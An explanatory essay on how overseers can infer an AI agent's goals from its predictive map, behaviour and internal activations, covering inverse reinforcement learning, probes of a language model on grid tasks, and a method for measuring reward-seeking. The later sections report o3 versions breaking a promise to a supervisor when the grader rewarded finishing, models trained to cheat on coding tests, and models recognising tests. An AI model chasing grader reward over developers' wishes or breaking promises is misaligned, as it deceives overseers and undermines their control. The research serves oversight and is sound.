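Goals are easier to detect in an agent built with successor features, because its list of feature weights, w, is already separate from its predictive map. *Basis for Intentions* (2022) treats w as a representation of the agent's goal. An overseer who knows what the features mean can read w directly, but w can only describe goals in terms of those features.

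### What the map alone leaves out

Without the values or the rewards, M is a poor guide to goals. In the row for state 1, the entry for state 3 is 0.9 and the entry for state 5 is 0.81. An overseer who ignored the agent's own position and took the largest remaining entry as the goal would choose the corridor (state 3) over the place with the reward (state 5). On any one-way route that the agent travels once, discounting gives the last state a smaller entry than the states before it, because the agent reaches it later.

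If the agent stayed at state 5 instead of ending its run there, M(1,5) would grow to 8.1 and state 5 would stand out. A charging station where a robot waits between jobs would also stand out, even if it isn't the robot's goal.

Comparing the agent with one that moves at random doesn't help much either. In the version with a choice at state 0, the agent always goes to state 1, and its row for state 0 contains 0.9 for state 1, 0.81 for state 3 and 0.729 for state 5. An agent that chose between the chains at random would have half of each value. The comparison shows that the agent prefers the upper chain, but not which state is its goal, because the ratio between the two agents' values is the same for all three states.

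The agent has no choices in the original chains, so M doesn't reflect any preference. M would be the same if state 5 gave a penalty of 10 instead of a reward.

### Why behaviour leaves goals ambiguous

Inferring rewards from an agent's choices is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) showed that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

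Ng and Russell suggested favouring rewards that make the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives. They also added a penalty that pushes the estimate towards rewards in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The penalty is sensible for an agent with one destination, but it could misrepresent an agent with many small aims.

Some of the ambiguity has an exact form. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied reward shaping, in which developers add extra rewards to help an agent learn. They proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for each step from s to s′ is

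γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ gives every state any number the developer likes. In the two chains, let Φ be 5 at state 3 and zero everywhere else. The step from 1 to 3 then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the step from 3 to 5 costs 5. Seen from state 1, that cost comes one step later and is worth 4.5, so the two cancel. An agent with these rewards would make the same choices as before, and no amount of watching would reveal the difference.

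Decoding the values would reveal it, because the shaped agent values state 3 at 4 instead of 9. The formula then gives 4.5 for state 1 and −5 for state 3, which are the extra rewards the agent receives on leaving those states. The overseer could easily misread these numbers as a sign that the agent is trying to reach state 3 and stay there, although the extra rewards have no effect on what it does. So even with an exact list of an agent's rewards, describing its goals can take some work.

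A second source of ambiguity is what the agent believes about its environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise patients' health. The AI knows exactly how well each treatment works for the patients it has seen. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper describes two world models that make the same predictions for the original patients. The table gives the chance of a good outcome under each model.

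| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The overseer knows that both are trying to improve patients' health, but can't tell from their past behaviour which AI has which model.

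Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own idea of health instead of the measure its developers use. If the two measures could be completely unrelated, the AI's past behaviour can't be used to predict what it will choose for the new patients. If the AI's measure agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure shows a patient is healthy, the overseer can conclude that the AI expects treatment 1 to be at most 0.64 worse than treatment 0, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. If the overseer knows the AI's goal exactly, the limit is 0.40. Neither limit is tight enough to rule out a treatment.

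An overseer can also mistake one of the two unknowns for the other. After the routes in the two chains change, an SR agent that still wants the reward of 10 starts at state 1 and ends up at state 6. An overseer who assumed the agent knew the new routes would infer that it preferred state 6. If the overseer had the agent's outdated map, they would see that the agent was trying to reach state 5.

Decoding the agent's map therefore helps infer its goals, and a transition graph is more useful for this than an ordinary successor representation. Inverse reinforcement learning compares the action an agent chose with the ones it could have chosen, and only the graph records those alternatives.

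### Goals as separate inputs

Systems that plan with explicit single steps often represent the goal separately from the map. The agents that Richens and colleagues analysed receive their goal as an input, and the transformers in *ALPINE* get their target from the prompt. The taxi network's goal compass similarly marks the goal, and researchers can both read and change it.

A separate goal marker can be much easier for an overseer to read than a whole table of rewards. The overseer can also move the marker to test whether it controls where the agent goes. If the agent heads for the new location by a sensible route, both the marker and the map affect its behavior.

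In all these systems, however, someone gave the agent its goal, so finding the marker shows that the agent has registered the goal it was given. An agent could represent its assigned destination accurately while something else also influenced its choices, and a probe trained to find the destination would miss the other influence.

### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) looked for a map and a goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with downloadable weights. They gave it text grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model could see the whole grid and reasoned in writing before it moved.

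The agent was generally competent, with 97.3% of its moves optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

Useless objects did affect the model. When a key opened a door that blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts on these grids and 75.5% on the same grids without the key, but with only about 100 pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

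Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. This is plausible, and it is a small example of an influence that an overseer would want to detect because it isn't part of the model's instructions. The model's preference for the route with the key is better evidence of this influence than the 75% figure, since the model made few wrong moves and some would have led towards the key anyway.

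To look for a map, the researchers took activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They trained probes to classify each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, was about 70% accurate overall and 75.7% accurate on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe was only 39.1% accurate on the same grids. The model's map is therefore much harder to read than the taxi network's, and a more powerful probe may construct part of the map itself instead of just reading it from the activations.

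The decoded maps were blurred. The probe found the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. When the researchers took only the most likely square, it was less than two steps from the true one on average, even on the largest grids. Walls were the least reliable part of the map, which matters for planning because a misplaced wall can change the whole route.

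Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against its own decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal there. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence for this is mixed. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, which explained its behaviour better than the decoded map did. Some wrong moves will also look right on an inaccurate map by chance, especially on open grids, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded map's score above the real grid's, but it also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

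The map became less distinct as the model reasoned. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% before the written reasoning to 60% after it, and the agent and the goal became harder to locate, while the next move became easier to predict. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves from the activations. It predicted all ten at once so that later predictions couldn't depend on earlier ones.

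| Moves that had to be correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning |

Random guessing would get all five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the later moves. Part of the improvement over guessing could come from simple regularities, such as a tendency to keep going straight. An overseer can't rely on a predicted plan that is wrong 93% of the time. The model chose one move at a time, so it may not have had a five-move plan.

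An overseer would best learn where the model is going by examining its internal state before it reasons, and what it will do next by examining that state afterwards. The model's written reasoning could supply some of the information that either reading misses, as long as it reflects how the model decides.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's activations at the tokens where the probes worked had no effect. Replacing every layer's activations at once did change the moves, but only at the tokens for the grid itself or at the token just before the answer. Replacing them at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different prompt, and replacing them at the token before the answer may only copy in a decision the model had already made for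 the other grid. The study therefore shows that the goal's approximate position can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses the representation the probes found.

The probes had no category for keys, so an overseer using them would have seen a goal marker in roughly the right place but no sign of the model's tendency to pursue keys.

### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

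Researchers can also test for a suspected goal without finding a map. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks will earn a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. In ordinary training both goals lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs so that each goal would lead to different behaviour.

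They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developers prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If f is one of the two behaviours, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developers prefer f).

A large positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader. Telling the model only about the grader would not be enough, because a model whose goal is to please its users might assume they share the grader's taste. Stating the preferences in the prompt is also a problem, because some models recognised this as a test and chose accordingly.

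The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, developers want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developers want the job finished | Gap |
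|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that the developers wanted honesty therefore made little difference when the grader was said to reward finishing the job, but learning that the grader wanted honesty made a very large difference.

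The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3 and 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

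Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose goals they knew. They trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for all three on short programming tasks, but on the other three tests the model trained to please users followed the grader slightly more than it followed users. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training. They may be right, but the method's clearest failure still has no independent explanation. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provide better support for the method. Cheating had raised the average gap on one coding choice from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

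This approach addresses the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described by comparing the same model under two sets of beliefs, chosen so that the possible goals lead to different behaviour. It is a revaluation test for goals, like the two-chain test for maps.

This method can only compare the parties that the researchers thought to include, and it doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A small gap may just mean that the model failed to recall the documents during the task. The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run, and the tasks were mostly short. More capable models might also notice that someone had planted the beliefs.

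Internal evidence could help with some of these problems, even if it isn't a map. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit for reward from those that are harder. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

### Which form helps more

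The SR has a limited advantage for detecting goals. If developers build an agent with a predictive map and a separate list of rewards or feature weights, an overseer can read the list and check it against the rewards calculated from r = V − γTV. A mismatch would show that something other than the listed rewards affects the agent's values. The check requires a known set of states or features, accurate values and the agent's own version of the map. None of the trained transformers described so far has provided all three.

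The equation can also be used without the SR. An overseer with a transition graph and the agent's policy can calculate T, and then needs the same decoded values to recover the same rewards. The SR saves a step in the calculation but gives no extra information about what the agent values.

For a network that nobody designed around an SR, a transition graph with a separate goal marker is more useful, because the overseer can use it to test a guess about the agent's goal. With the two robots, the overseer could search the graph for a junction where the charging station and the storeroom lie in different directions, then see which way the robot turns. If there is no such junction, the overseer could use the graph to find a door to lock so that only one of the two goals requires a detour. The overseer can't predict that detour from an SR until the agent has updated the SR.

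The test works only if the overseer has thought of the right goals and the robot doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test. Editing the goal marker inside the network avoids staging a scene, but so far this has been done mainly in small networks with a known destination. For a language model that handles email or writes code, researchers may not have a list of states or a marker to move. Højmark and colleagues' method is easier to apply to such a model because it requires only a list of the parties whose wishes might conflict.
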